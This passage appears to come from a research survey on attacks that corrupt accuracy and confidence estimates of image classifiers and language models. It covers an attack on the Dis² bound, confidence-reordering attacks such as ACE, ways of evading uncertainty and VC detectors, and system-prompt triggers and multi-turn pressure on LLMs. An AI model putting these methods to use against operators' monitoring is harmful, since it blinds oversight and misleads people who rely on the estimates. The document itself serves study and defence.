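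The number of examples needed to check directly whether the training and target distributions are the same grows exponentially with the number of features. Klivans and colleagues instead compare only the moments of the inputs up to some degree $k$, which are the averages of products of up to $k$ features. If these match, the learner fits a polynomial of degree $k$ to the training labels and uses its sign as the answer. The squared difference between two polynomials is also a polynomial, so its average depends only on moments. Two polynomials that are close on the training inputs must therefore also be close on the target inputs. The method works only if the true labelling lies between two low-degree polynomials that are close together.

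This covers halfspaces (classes separated by a flat boundary), intersections of several halfspaces, decision trees and some logical formulas, when the training inputs follow a normal distribution or are uniformly random bit strings. The computation can be heavy, with about 4.6 million moments to compare for 100 features and $k=4$. For some other classes, such as convex sets, Klivans and colleagues prove that every learner with these two properties needs time exponential in the number of features, although ordinary learning is faster.

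When no classifier in the class is perfect, the guarantee weakens. Let $\lambda$ be the smallest sum of source error and target error that a single classifier in the class can achieve. The guaranteed bound on target error is then a constant times $\lambda$, plus $\epsilon$, and no learner can avoid the dependence on $\lambda$. The operator can't compute $\lambda$ without target labels. An attacker can raise it by choosing inputs on which every classifier in the class does badly, so a learner that accepts may still have a high error.

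The guarantee also covers only the classifier that the learner returns, whereas an operator usually wants to know about a model that is already running. If the learner accepts, the operator can still bound that model's error. For example, if the returned classifier has target error at most $\epsilon$ and the running model disagrees with it on 12% of the target inputs, the running model's error is at most 12% plus $\epsilon$. But the learner may reject after any change in the input distribution, even a harmless one, because completeness covers only target inputs distributed like the training inputs. An attacker can therefore easily deprive the operator of an estimate by changing the inputs.

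### Certificates for small changes

The remaining kind of guarantee limits how far the attacker can change each input. It suits images, where an attacker may want alterations too small for people to notice. One way to obtain it is randomised smoothing, in which the operator runs the model on many copies of an input with random normal noise added and averages the probabilities. The averaged probability can't change abruptly from one input to a nearby one. If it is $p$ for some class at one input, then at every input within distance $r$ it lies between

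$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac r\sigma\right)\quad\text{and}\quad\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac r\sigma\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

The operator sees only the altered input but can use the same limits to bound the confidence on the original. Suppose every answer on a batch has smoothed confidence 0.95 and the attacker can move each input by at most half of $\sigma$. Each confidence was then at least 0.87 before the alteration, and since that is above one half, the predicted class was the same. If AC would have been exact on the unaltered inputs, at least 87% of the answers are right, whereas AC on the altered batch gives 95%. For ATC, the operator can similarly count only the answers whose lower limit is above the threshold and subtract the share whose class the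 attacker could have changed.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the permitted change grows. In the same example, the lower limit on accuracy is 74% for a change of one $\sigma$ and 56% for 1.5 $\sigma$. Beyond about 1.64 $\sigma$, the attacker could have changed every answer, so the bound no longer guarantees any accuracy. A larger $\sigma$ protects against larger changes, but the noise also hides detail that the model needs, which usually lowers ordinary accuracy. The method also requires running the model many times on each input.

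Even a perfect certificate of this kind only extends an accuracy estimate from the unaltered inputs to the altered ones. It relies on AC being right about the unaltered inputs, and AC can be wrong by 30 points on unfamiliar subtypes. Rewording a question or pasting a large coloured rectangle over a picture may also change the input far more than the limits can usefully cover. An attacker can even stay within the permitted distance without altering anything, by sending photographs chosen because the model misclassifies them.

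## Attacks on image classifiers and their accuracy estimates

Small changes to images can push the Dis² bound below a model's true error. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) showed this in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* by attacking the bound directly, which they call "a setting not considered in prior work". Other attacks on image classifiers distort the confidence of individual predictions. Studies of those attacks mostly measure ranking or uncertainty, so the attacks' effect on AC or ATC has to be inferred.

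### The attack on Dis²

The Dis² bound is the model's source error, plus the rise in the critic's disagreement with the model from source to target data, plus an allowance for sampling error. An attacker who alters target images can change two things, the critic's disagreement with the model and the model's own error. In the notation used for Dis² above, the attacker tries to make

$$e_T(h,h')-e_T(h,y^*)$$

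as small as possible, treating the other terms as fixed. The first term falls when the critic $h'$ gives the same answer as the model $h$, and the second term grows when the model is wrong. The ideal altered image is therefore one that the model and the critic misread in the same way.

Suppose the model has 10% source error and the critic disagrees with it on 5% of source images. The attacker makes the model misclassify half of the target images, but the critic disagrees with it on only 15% of them. Disagreement has risen by 10 percentage points, so the bound on target error is 20% plus the sampling allowance, while the true error is 50%.

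The operator trains the critic on target images, so altering them changes the critic too. Marchant and colleagues allow for this by working in 20 rounds. In each round, they alter both the images that the operator will use to measure disagreement and those that train the critic, then train the critic a little further. They also replace the two error counts with smooth losses, because a count doesn't show which small change to a pixel would help.

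The attacker uses the model's weights, the correct labels of the target images, and the source data used to train the critic. The changes to the images are small, at most 4 on the usual 0–255 scale for each colour value.

Marchant and colleagues used eight of Rosenfeld and Garg's image collections and added iWildCam, a set of photographs from wildlife cameras. They trained the models in the standard way, without domain-adversarial methods, and attacked 0, 12.5, 25 or 50% of the target images. They gave the critics the model's logits as input and did not attack the looser version of Dis² that uses the full features.

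### How often the bound fails

Several losses can be used to train the critic to disagree, and the choice affects the bound. Marchant and colleagues compared three: the loss from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, the loss that Rosenfeld and Garg designed for Dis², and a new one of their own. The table counts failures, where the true error exceeded the bound, on 13 of the shifts in their results.

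| Share of images attacked | Hypothesis-test loss | Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | New loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 12.5% | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 25% | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 8 | 3 |

With Rosenfeld and Garg's loss, the bound held on all 13 shifts before the attack but failed on 8 of them once the attack altered half the images. Four of the five bounds that still held were 100%, which no error rate can exceed. The only informative bound that held was 85.6%, on CIFAR-100 images with a spatter effect, where the true error was 50.7%.

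The failures with this loss ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points and averaged about 11. The sampling allowance has already been subtracted from these gaps, so the critic's disagreement fell short by more than these figures. The next table shows four shifts in detail, in percent. Entity13 and Entity30 test familiar object classes with unfamiliar subtypes, and FMoW consists of satellite images.

| Shift | Images attacked | True error | Bound, Rosenfeld and Garg's loss | Bound, new loss |
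|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 0% | 16.9 | 26.5 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 with frost | 50% | 35.7 | 27.0 | 51.9 |
| Entity13 | 0% | 46.5 | 48.4 | 44.2 |
| Entity13 | 50% | 69.7 | 44.9 | 47.0 |
| Entity30 | 0% | 64.8 | 71.5 | 71.8 |
| Entity30 | 50% | 81.2 | 61.9 | 70.5 |
| FMoW, 2016–18 | 0% | 47.1 | 74.5 | 95.3 |
| FMoW, 2016–18 | 50% | 71.7 | 69.7 | 92.5 |

On the frosted images, the true error more than doubled, but the older bound rose by only half a point. On Entity30, the true error rose by 16 points while the older bound fell by almost 10, so an operator comparing the bounds for the two batches would have concluded that the model was doing better on the second.

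The attack did not have to make the model misclassify every altered image. If the attacked half of the frosted images resembled the rest beforehand, the model misclassified about 55% of the attacked images afterwards. The same calculation gives about 93% on Entity13. The attacker has to cause errors and keep the critic in agreement while changing each image only slightly, so some images probably stay correctly classified because the change that achieves the second aim does not achieve the first.

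These figures could overstate or understate the danger. Marchant and colleagues ran the attack once per shift and warn against comparing individual shifts, since training the critics and running the attack both involve chance. They also designed the altered images to attack the bound with the new loss, then reused them for the other losses, so an attack aimed directly at Rosenfeld and Garg's version might damage it more. But few attackers would control half of a stream and also have the weights, the labels and the source data. When the attacker controlled 12.5% of the stream, the older bound failed on only one of the 13 shifts.

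The study did not record the model's confidence on the altered images, so it does not show whether AC or ATC would have done better or worse than Dis².

### Why the critic's training loss matters

A bound can fail because no available critic disagrees enough, or because training misses a critic that does. The new loss addresses the second problem. Let $y$ be the model's answer to some input, $K$ the number of classes, and $q_c$ the probability that the critic gives to class $c$. On source data, all three methods reward agreement with the usual loss $-\log q_y$. On target data, the loss from the hypothesis test is

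$$-\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\ne y}\log q_c ,$$

which is smallest when the critic spreads its probability evenly over all the classes other than $y$. But to disagree, the critic only needs one other class to come out on top, and spreading makes that harder.

If an input is twice as common in the target data as in the source data, the best critic disagrees with the model on it, because disagreeing gains twice as much on target data as it loses on source data. In a problem with ten classes, the critic that minimises the combined loss instead gives the model's predicted class $y$ a probability of one third and each of the other nine classes about 7%. Class $y$ is still the most likely, so this critic agrees with the model. With ten classes, this mistake occurs for inputs that are between one and nine times as common in the target data as in the source data.

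Rosenfeld and Garg's loss compares the score for $y$ with the average score of the other classes, which causes a milder form of the same problem. With ten classes, it fails for inputs that are between 1 and 1.8 times as common in the target data as in the source data. Marchant and colleagues prove that neither loss is Bayes consistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that minimizing it can fail to find the best critic even with unlimited data and a critic flexible enough to represent any function. The problem disappears with two classes because there is only one other class to choose.

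Their own loss is

$$-\log(1-q_y),$$

which lowers the probability of $y$ without dictating where the rest goes. In the example, the critic again gives $y$ one third, but it may now put the remaining two thirds on a single class and so disagree.

Marchant and colleagues claim to prove that minimising this loss always yields the best critic, but they assume that a critic can agree with the model only by giving $y$ a probability above one half. That is false with three or more classes. A critic that gives $y$ one third and spreads the rest over nine other classes agrees with the model and has exactly the same loss as the one that disagrees. Minimising the new loss can therefore yield the best critic, but is not guaranteed to. The operator could fix this by treating the critic as disagreeing whenever $q_y$ is below one half and taking the most probable other class as its answer.

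In tests without an attack, the new loss reached the largest discrepancy in almost 80% of 130 combinations of shift and model. On models with domain-adversarial training, where Dis² is weakest, it reduced the number of failures from 13 to 6. When Marchant and colleagues attacked half the images, it beat both older losses on every shift.

More disagreement also means a looser bound. With the new loss, the bound allows an error of up to 57% on frosted CIFAR-10 images, where the actual error is 17%, and on five of the 13 shifts above it is 100% at every attack rate. At the highest attack rate, the bound still failed on three of the other eight shifts, where the actual error exceeded it by 4, 11 and 23 points. Marchant and colleagues write that the new loss had the fewest failures at every attack rate, but without an attack its bound failed on Entity13, where the bound with Rosenfeld and Garg's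 loss held.

A better loss can't remove the remaining failures if every linear critic agrees with the model on the altered images. This can happen when the altered images' logits are similar to those of source images.

### Making the wrong answers the most confident

An attacker can also leave every answer as it is and change only the confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) describes a method for this called Attack on Confidence Estimation (ACE). ACE alters each image to lower the model's confidence if its answer is right and raise it if the answer is wrong. If a change would alter the answer, ACE halves the change and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so checking it against labels does not reveal the attack.

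Galil and El-Yaniv measure the attack's effect by sorting the answers by confidence, computing the error rate among the most confident 1%, 2%, and so on up to the whole set, and averaging these rates. For EfficientNetB0, a network with 77.7% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs, this average was 0.069 before the attack. Sorting the answers at random would give about 0.223, the overall error rate. The worst possible order, with every wrong answer ahead of every right one, would give about 0.558. The strongest attack by someone with the network's weights raised the average to 0.553, and almost all of the 20% most confident answers were then wrong.

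The strongest of these changes was limited to 0.005 on a scale from 0 to 1, or just over one step out of 255, and the average change that ACE used was about half that. Attacks on accuracy usually need larger changes because they have to move an image across the boundary between two classes, while ACE only has to reorder images on their own sides of it. Galil and El-Yaniv also tested much smaller limits, down to a hundredth of a step, but an attacker couldn't make changes that small in ordinary image files, which store only whole steps.

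The attack is weaker without the model's weights, but it still works. Galil and El-Yaniv computed the changes on ten ResNet50 networks and applied them to other models, using only the labels that those models returned. With a limit of 0.005, the average error measure for EfficientNetB0 rose to 0.185, which is still better than random order. With a limit of 0.05, or about 13 steps, it reached 0.301. A separate ResNet50 reached 0.437 with the smaller limit, probably because it closely resembled the ten networks used to compute the changes.

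Galil and El-Yaniv did not compute AC or ATC. On a model that is mostly right, ACE would probably make both estimates too low, as an underconfidence attack would, because it lowers confidence in most of the answers even though it raises confidence in the errors. Suppose a model is right 78% of the time, and after the attack its right answers have confidence 0.5 and its wrong ones 0.9. AC then estimates an accuracy of 59%. If every right answer falls below ATC's threshold and every wrong one rises above it, ATC counts only the wrong ones and estimates 22%.

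For a model that is mostly wrong, the estimates become too high instead of too low. With 30% accuracy and the same confidences as before, the AC estimate is 78% and the ATC estimate is 70%. The attacker can also cause an overestimate for an accurate model by raising confidence only on the wrong answers. If confidence on the 22% of answers that are wrong goes from 0.5 to 0.9, AC rises by about 9 points. The attacker can also lower confidence on right answers by exactly as much in total as it rises on wrong ones. AC then stays correct, but an operator who sends only low-confidence answers to human reviewers would send them correct answers instead of errors.

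An attacker using ACE must know which answers are right, and Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that this makes large-scale attacks difficult. They suggest that the attacker could use a more accurate model's predictions in place of labels, or ignore correctness. For instance, someone trying to ruin a lender could raise the model's confidence in every decision to approve a loan.

### Raising confidence without labels

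Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, describe attacks that need no labels because they lower uncertainty on every input. They worked mainly with two methods that measure uncertainty from several predictions per image. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network many times with random parts switched off, and a deep ensemble uses several separately trained networks. The system treats an answer as uncertain if the predictions vary widely or their average has high entropy.

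Their simplest attack alters the image to increase the average probability of the class the model already favours. This makes the separate predictions more alike and lowers the entropy. A second attack directly reduces the variation between the predictions. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 steps out of 255, neither attack reduced accuracy, and the first lowered both measures of uncertainty more than the second did.

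The attacks pushed the variance of deep ensembles down to around $10^{-6}$, compared with around $10^{-4}$ for networks trained with dropout. Ledda and colleagues conclude that ensembles are the least robust of the methods they tested. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that an ensemble resisted ACE better than a single network, and that larger ensembles resisted it better still. The two studies used different attacks and measures. Ledda and colleagues took up to 150 small steps with full access to all five networks and measured how far uncertainty fell. Galil and El-Yaniv took a single step, shrinking it when necessary, and measured whether wrong answers moved ahead of right ones in confidence. An operator shouldn't count on ensembles or dropout to resist a determined attacker.

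The effects on AC and ATC are easier to infer here than for ACE, though Ledda and colleagues did not measure them. Lower entropy generally means a higher top probability, and ATC can use entropy as its score. If the attack succeeds on every image, AC approaches 100% and nearly every answer passes ATC's threshold, while accuracy does not change.

How far an attack that raises confidence can inflate the accuracy estimate depends on how often the model is wrong. If the model is right on 95% of images, even 100% confidence on every image makes average confidence (AC) only 5 points too high. The same attack causes a far larger error on inputs the model usually misclassifies.

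Ledda and colleagues tested such a case with 600 images from CIFAR-10 and 900 from CIFAR-100. The models had learned only the CIFAR-10 classes, which CIFAR-100 doesn't share, so their answers to the other 900 images count as wrong and accuracy can't exceed 40%. Before the attack, the models' uncertainty distinguished the unfamiliar images well. After an attack on those images alone, some of the uncertainty methods began to reject familiar images first. If a model's confidence had averaged close to 1 on the unfamiliar images and 0.9 on the familiar ones, AC would have estimated its accuracy at about 96%. Some of that error would exist without an attack, because classifiers are often too confident on unfamiliar images, but the attack adds to it by removing their remaining uncertainty.

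### Errors and confidence together

The attack that harms AC most changes the classifier's answer and then raises confidence in the new one, so accuracy falls while the estimate rises. Ledda and colleagues describe how this happens. At first, the altered image moves towards the boundary between the right class and a wrong one, and uncertainty grows. Once it crosses the boundary, further changes in the same direction make the wrong class more probable, and uncertainty falls.

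How well AC estimates accuracy therefore depends heavily on when the attacker stops. An ordinary attack may stop as soon as the model's answer becomes wrong, when the image is still near the decision boundary and the model is unsure. Such attacks lower both accuracy and confidence, so AC may track the drop reasonably well. If the attacker continues past that point, the model becomes confident in its wrong answer, though this generally takes a larger change to the image.

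Researchers have tried to use uncertainty to detect attacks. One detector, described by Ledda and colleagues, measured the variance between dropout predictions for each image and rejected those with high variance. It caught 96% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and wrongly rejected 1% of normal ones. Carlini and Wagner then designed an attack to produce both a wrong answer and low variance. It got past the detector 98% of the time, but required notably large changes to the images. A later attack was designed to produce more than 95% confidence in the wrong class while keeping uncertainty no higher than on the original image.

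If such inputs make up a fifth of a stream and the model gives them an average confidence of 0.95, they alone add 19 points to AC's error. By comparison, the attack that raised confidence without changing any answers could add at most 5 points on the 95%-accurate model, even if it were applied to every image.

### Adversarial training as a defence

Adversarial training, the standard defence against altered images, repeatedly searches for small changes that would make the model wrong and trains it to classify the altered images correctly. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, argue that this also protects the model's confidence estimates, without any defence designed for that purpose.

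Their argument uses a problem with two classes, A and B. Let $z$ be the true probability that an input belongs to A. Ordinary training, with unlimited data, leads the model to report $z$ itself. Now suppose an attacker can move the reported probability by up to $\beta$ in either direction. If the model reports $\alpha$, the attacker lowers this to $\alpha-\beta$ when the label is A and raises it by $\beta$ when the label is B. The average loss on the altered inputs is

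$$-z\log(\alpha-\beta)-(1-z)\log(1-\alpha-\beta),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$\alpha=z-\beta(2z-1).$$

Adversarial training therefore moves the reported probability towards one half. For example, it is 0.74 when $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.2$. An attacker who wants to raise the model's confidence starts from a lower value and needs a larger change to reach any given level. Adversarial training also makes it harder to move an image to the boundary, where uncertainty is greatest, which limits underconfidence attacks.

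The lower starting point may not protect an accuracy estimate, however, because operators usually calibrate the confidence on source data first. In the example, calibration would raise 0.74 back to 0.9. The attacker can raise the raw value by 0.2, to 0.94, which the usual method of rescaling the logits turns into about 0.997. The true probability is still 0.9, so AC overestimates accuracy on these inputs by almost 10 points, compared with 4 without calibration. ATC doesn't benefit from the lower starting point either, because its threshold comes from the same underconfident scores and is therefore lower too. Both estimators would benefit if adversarial training reduced $\beta$, which is how far the attacker can move the score.

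The experiments use 23 adversarially trained models from RobustBench, a public collection of defended classifiers. Fifteen classify CIFAR-10 images and eight classify ImageNet photographs. For each image, Ledda and colleagues searched for the highest and lowest entropy an attacker could reach, with changes of up to 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. The range between the two covers every possible aim of an attack on confidence, since an attacker may want to raise some scores and lower others. The researchers conclude that adversarial training makes uncertainty estimates more secure under common attacks.

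One of their tests comes close to testing AC directly under attack. It measures calibration error without taking absolute values, which gives AC's error apart from sign and some rounding. They report that the adversarially trained models were robust in this test too.

Galil and El-Yaniv ran ACE on an adversarially trained model and reached a less favourable conclusion. Their results suggest that standard adversarial training gives no significant protection against the attack. The two findings are compatible because they concern different kinds of damage. If a model's confidences all lie close together, an attack may be able to move them only slightly, but that is enough to rank wrong answers above right ones. Adversarial training could then keep AC roughly correct while the ranking breaks down. The 2024 study covers many more models, so it deserves more weight on how far the scores move.

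In the 2024 test, Ledda and colleagues computed the changes on the defended models themselves, with full access to the weights and 150 steps for each image, so the attacker could adapt to the defence. But they kept the changes within the budgets that RobustBench uses to evaluate these models, and a real attacker may exceed those budgets.

Ledda and colleagues describe two defences that Obadinma and colleagues designed specifically against confidence attacks. One trains models on images altered to cause the worst possible calibration. The other rescales low scores into a higher range after training, which could itself cause overconfidence on uncertain inputs. Obadinma and colleagues also devised an attack that gives each image a random confidence target. It does less damage than the most extreme attack, but the resulting confidences look more natural, so an operator who monitors their distribution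 is less likely to notice the attack.

### Detecting attacks from the pattern of confidences

Instead of hardening the model, an operator can look for signs of an attack in a batch of unlabelled outputs. Hemmati, Ahmari and colleagues (2025), in *Volatility in Certainty (VC)*, propose one such signal. For each image, they take the gap between the two highest class probabilities. They sort these gaps from smallest to largest, $\delta_1\le\delta_2\le\dots\le\delta_N$, and compute the squared logarithm of the ratio between each gap and the next:

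$$\left(\log\frac{\delta_{k+1}}{\delta_k+\epsilon_0}\right)^2,$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. VC is the average of these values over the middle 60% of the list. It is low when the sorted gaps rise smoothly and high when there are jumps.

Hemmati and colleagues tested VC on two small networks for handwritten digits and a larger one for CIFAR-10. They altered images with the Fast Gradient Sign Method, which takes a single step in the direction that most increases the model's loss. As the attack grew stronger or covered more of the images, accuracy fell and VC rose. The correlation between accuracy and the logarithm of VC was between −0.85 and −0.99. In sets of 1,000 images, altering 5% of them was enough for a statistically significant change.

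These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. Within each test, Hemmati and colleagues varied the strength or share of one attack on one dataset, and almost any quantity that changes steadily with the attack would correlate with accuracy. Estimating accuracy from VC also requires fitting a curve on labelled data, and the curve may differ for another attack. VC also depends on batch size. Doubling the number of similar images roughly halves the distance between neighbouring gaps, which cuts VC to about a quarter, so the operator has to compare batches of equal size. During training on normal images, the correlation was −0.88 when accuracy was above 50% but only −0.13 when it was below, so VC may be least reliable when the model is least accurate.

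Hemmati and colleagues did not test VC against an attacker who knew of it, but the formula suggests that such an attacker could easily manipulate it. Suppose the gaps in a batch of 1,000 images are evenly spread between 0.2 and 1, and an overconfidence attack moves them all to between 0.98 and 1. Neighbouring gaps become almost equal, so VC falls by a factor of several thousand. An operator who has learned that low VC goes with high accuracy would think accuracy had greatly improved. An attacker could also leave VC unchanged by crafting misclassified images whose gaps match those of the images they replace, as in the earlier example of 1,000 questions.

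## Attacks on the confidence of language and vision-language models

An attacker can change the question a language model receives, the operator's instructions or the rest of the conversation. The attacker can also change the image given to a vision-language model, which answers questions about pictures. Three recent studies measure how such changes affect confidence. None tests an accuracy estimate for a whole dataset, but Obadinma and Zhu's reports enough figures to work out the errors of AC and DoC in some cases. Those errors are often not in the direction the attacker pushed the confidence.

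### Attacks that lower stated confidence

Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, attacked the percentages that models give when asked how sure they are. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo on three question sets: MedMCQA (medical entrance exams, four options), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions, four options) and StrategyQA (true-or-false questions that take several steps of reasoning). They asked for confidence in four ways: the model had to give an answer and a percentage directly, reason first, give a percentage for each step, or answer three times with some randomness. When the model answered three times, they took the most common answer and averaged the three percentages.

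The attacker in these tests sees only the model's text output. It rewords the question, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or the worked example in the prompt, and keeps a change if the model's stated confidence falls. Some versions use synonyms, and others add typos or swap and delete words. An automatic check rejects texts that are less than 80% similar in meaning to the original, and the search stops once the model's answer changes.

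These are all underconfidence attacks. Changing the question with one synonym method lowered mean stated confidence by about 6 points, and random word changes lowered it by about 8, averaged over models, question sets and ways of asking. The random word changes also altered 42% of the right answers and 74% of the wrong ones. On two larger models, Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o, confidence fell by 4 to 7 points on average, and 13 to 27% of right answers changed. Changing the system prompt worked somewhat better, and the strongest method lowered confidence by 11 points.

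Answers changed much more easily than confidence did. As Obadinma and Zhu deleted words from the questions, starting with the most important, more and more answers changed, but mean confidence stayed within 15 points of its original value even after most of the question was gone. If a model remains this confident when its answers are wrong, AC will overestimate its accuracy.

### Lower confidence, but estimates that are too high

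AC becomes too high when accuracy falls further than confidence. This happened when Llama-3-8B answered TruthfulQA questions directly. The reported percentages imply that it got 126 of 200 questions right, or 63%. Its mean stated confidence was 87.1%, so AC was 24.1 points too high before any attack. The attack with typing errors then changed 92 of the right answers and 66 of the wrong ones. Even if all 66 became right, accuracy was at most 50%, while mean confidence was still 80.8%. AC's error therefore grew to at least 30.8 points, although the attack was designed to lower confidence.

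An attacker who knew the correct answers could do much more damage by altering only the 126 questions that the model got right. Accuracy would fall to 17%. Because the other 74 questions would keep their original scores, mean confidence would be at least 80.8%, and AC would overestimate accuracy by at least 64 points.

On true-or-false questions, the same attack can improve accuracy, because changing a wrong answer normally makes it right. When Llama-3-8B reasoned before answering, it got 108 of 200 StrategyQA questions right. Typing errors changed 51 of the right answers and all 92 wrong ones, which would leave 149 right. Mean confidence fell from 92.4% to 85.1%, so AC's error would have shrunk from 38 points to 11.

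Obadinma and Zhu report that their attacks made the models noticeably underconfident. The TruthfulQA figures above show the opposite for at least one combination of model and question set. Their confidence figures for altered questions also omit any increases. The fall in mean confidence equals the share of questions on which confidence fell times the average fall on those questions, so they must have counted any question on which confidence rose as unchanged.

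Their most striking result, that an attack changed 100% of the right answers, comes partly from TruthfulQA with reasoning first, where the percentages imply that Llama-3-8B answered only 7 of 200 questions correctly. Guessing would get about 50 right, so something was probably wrong with the set-up, which weakens the result. The model's mean stated confidence was still 86.7%, so AC overestimated its accuracy by 83 points even without an attack.

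### Attacks on accuracy alone

Obadinma and Zhu also tested film reviews from AdvGLUE, a collection of adversarial texts. Other researchers had altered these reviews to cause errors, without regard to confidence, and the models had to classify them as positive or negative. Obadinma and Zhu report both mean confidence and accuracy, so the errors of AC and DoC can be calculated by subtraction. In the table, a positive error means that the estimate is too high. For DoC, the unaltered reviews serve as the source data.

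| Model and way of asking | Mean confidence, % | Accuracy, % | AC error, points | DoC error, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, direct | 74.0 → 71.0 | 61.8 → 42.0 | +12.2 → +29.0 | +16.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, reasoning first | 88.2 → 87.2 | 44.3 → 42.0 | +43.9 → +45.2 | +1.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, step by step | 80.2 → 81.3 | 49.0 → 48.1 | +31.2 → +33.2 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3-8B, three samples | 74.6 → 69.6 | 51.9 → 51.9 | +22.7 → +17.7 | −5.0 |
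| GPT-3.5, direct | 92.7 → 90.4 | 100 → 86.3 | −7.3 → +4.1 | +11.4 |
| GPT-3.5, reasoning first | 93.5 → 89.7 | 100 → 87.0 | −6.5 → +2.7 | +9.2 |
| GPT-3.5, step by step | 90.3 → 85.6 | 100 → 86.3 | −9.7 → −0.7 | +9.0 |
| GPT-3.5, three samples | 94.6 → 90.7 | 100 → 85.5 | −5.4 → +5.2 | +10.6 |

GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 13 to 14.5 points, while its confidence fell by only 2 to 5. AC had underestimated accuracy on the original reviews, so its estimate was closer to the truth on the altered ones. DoC corrects for that starting error, so it overestimates accuracy on the altered reviews by 9 to 11 points. Averaging over three samples did not protect GPT-3.5.

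The Llama rows are harder to interpret. With only two possible labels, most of Llama's accuracies are close to guessing even on the unaltered reviews, so in three of the four rows it had little accuracy to lose. In the direct row, where accuracy fell substantially, DoC would have overestimated it by 17 points.

Obadinma and Zhu did not try to raise stated confidence. They argue that such attacks would have less room to raise it, since models usually state high confidence already. GPT-3.5 often stated more than 90%, so an attacker could add at most a few points to its average confidence (AC). An attacker could widen the gap between AC and accuracy more by making the model's answers wrong without changing its confidence.

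### Trigger words and attempted defences

Most of these attacks search for a new change for each question. Obadinma and Zhu also looked for a single sequence of 20 words that lowers confidence on many questions when added to the system prompt. They started with random sequences of words about uncertainty, kept those that lowered confidence most, and recombined them over 20 to 50 rounds. With their settings, this takes roughly 36,000 to 65,000 calls to the model.

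The resulting triggers lowered mean confidence by 10.3 points on Llama-3-8B and 1.6 points on GPT-3.5. A version that uses natural sentences lowered it by 3.4 and 6.7 points, respectively. As a control, Obadinma and Zhu added random words about uncertainty, which lowered Llama's mean confidence by only 0.3 points but changed 45% of its right answers and 62% of its wrong ones. It's unclear how far accuracy fell, because some of the wrong answers may have become right. If it fell substantially, the random words would have caused a larger error in AC's estimate than the optimised ones did.

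An altered system prompt also affects every question that follows, so the attacker can do more damage than someone who controls only a small share of the inputs.

The defences that Obadinma and Zhu tested worked poorly. They tried paraphrasing the prompt, changing it at random (SmoothLLM) and filtering out suspicious text. In most settings, the filters missed most of the attacked prompts. Paraphrasing and random changes shifted confidence on ordinary prompts as well as attacked ones. In one test, paraphrasing StrategyQA prompts that contained no trigger raised Llama's mean confidence by 24.8 points. If accuracy stayed the same, an operator who switched on this defence after measuring source confidence would get a DoC estimate 24.8 points too high. To avoid this, the operator would have to apply the same defence to the source data.

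### Pressure over several turns

An attacker with only an ordinary user's access can also leave the question unchanged and argue with the answer. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) tested nine reasoning models, which write out extended reasoning before they answer. Whenever a model answered a multiple-choice question correctly, they sent it eight follow-up messages in random order. The messages expressed doubt or disagreement, suggested a particular wrong answer, or appealed to emotion, expertise or majority opinion.

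Most models resisted the pressure well. GPT-5.1 gave the right answer after 98.9% of the follow-ups. Claude-4.5 was the least stable model, with 86.3% overall and 78.3% in the fourth round. Suggesting a specific wrong answer was among the most effective kinds of pressure on every model.

Li and colleagues measured confidence from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's final answer. The scores averaged 93.5%, with a standard deviation of 4.4 points. Their correlation with correctness was 0.07, which was not statistically significant, and the AUROC was 0.57. They conclude that the models are nearly as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, and suggest that long reasoning makes models highly confident.

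But part of this clustering probably comes from the formula, which takes the geometric mean of five token probabilities. The first four tokens are a fixed phrase that introduces the answer, and only the fifth is the answer. If the model is certain of the fixed phrase and gives its answer a probability of $p$, the score is $p^{1/5}$. An answer with a probability of 0.5 then scores 87%, and a pure guess among four options scores 76%. The lowest score Li and colleagues observed was 75%. An average of 93.5% would correspond to a probability of only about 0.71 for the answer. An operator who used this score in AC would have to calibrate it first.

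The clustering didn't make AC too high in this experiment either. The confidence analysis covers 579 questions, nearly the same number that GPT-5.1 first answered correctly, so the scores probably come from that model alone. They averaged 93.5%, while the model's accuracy under pressure was 98 to 99%, so AC would have been about 5 points too low. Scores like these can make AC too high when accuracy falls, because they may not fall with it. If Claude-4.5's scores had also averaged 93.5%, AC would have been 7 points too high over the whole conversation and 15 points too high in the fourth round.

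Li and colleagues also tested a defence that had worked for earlier models, in which the operator adds the confidence scores to the conversation for the model to use. On GPT-5.1, accuracy was 98.5% without the defence, 98.3% with the measured scores and 98.9% with random numbers in their place. These small differences give no reason to think that the measured scores helped.

### Changing confidence while the answer stays the same

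ACE, the attack on image classifiers, can reverse a confidence ranking without changing any answers. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer*, Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) did the same to four vision-language models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The attacker knows the model's weights, can change each colour value in the image by at most 8 steps out of 255, and must keep the model's answer identical to the last character. For each image, the researchers searched separately for the lowest and highest confidence compatible with that answer.

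They attacked seven confidence estimators:

- the probability of the answer's tokens;
- two probes, which are small classifiers trained on the vectors inside the network, one reading the end of the question and the other the end of the answer;
- a method that measures how stable the answer is when the network's internal vectors change slightly, and a variant of it;
- a combination of the individual estimators;
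- a probe that also takes the answer into account.

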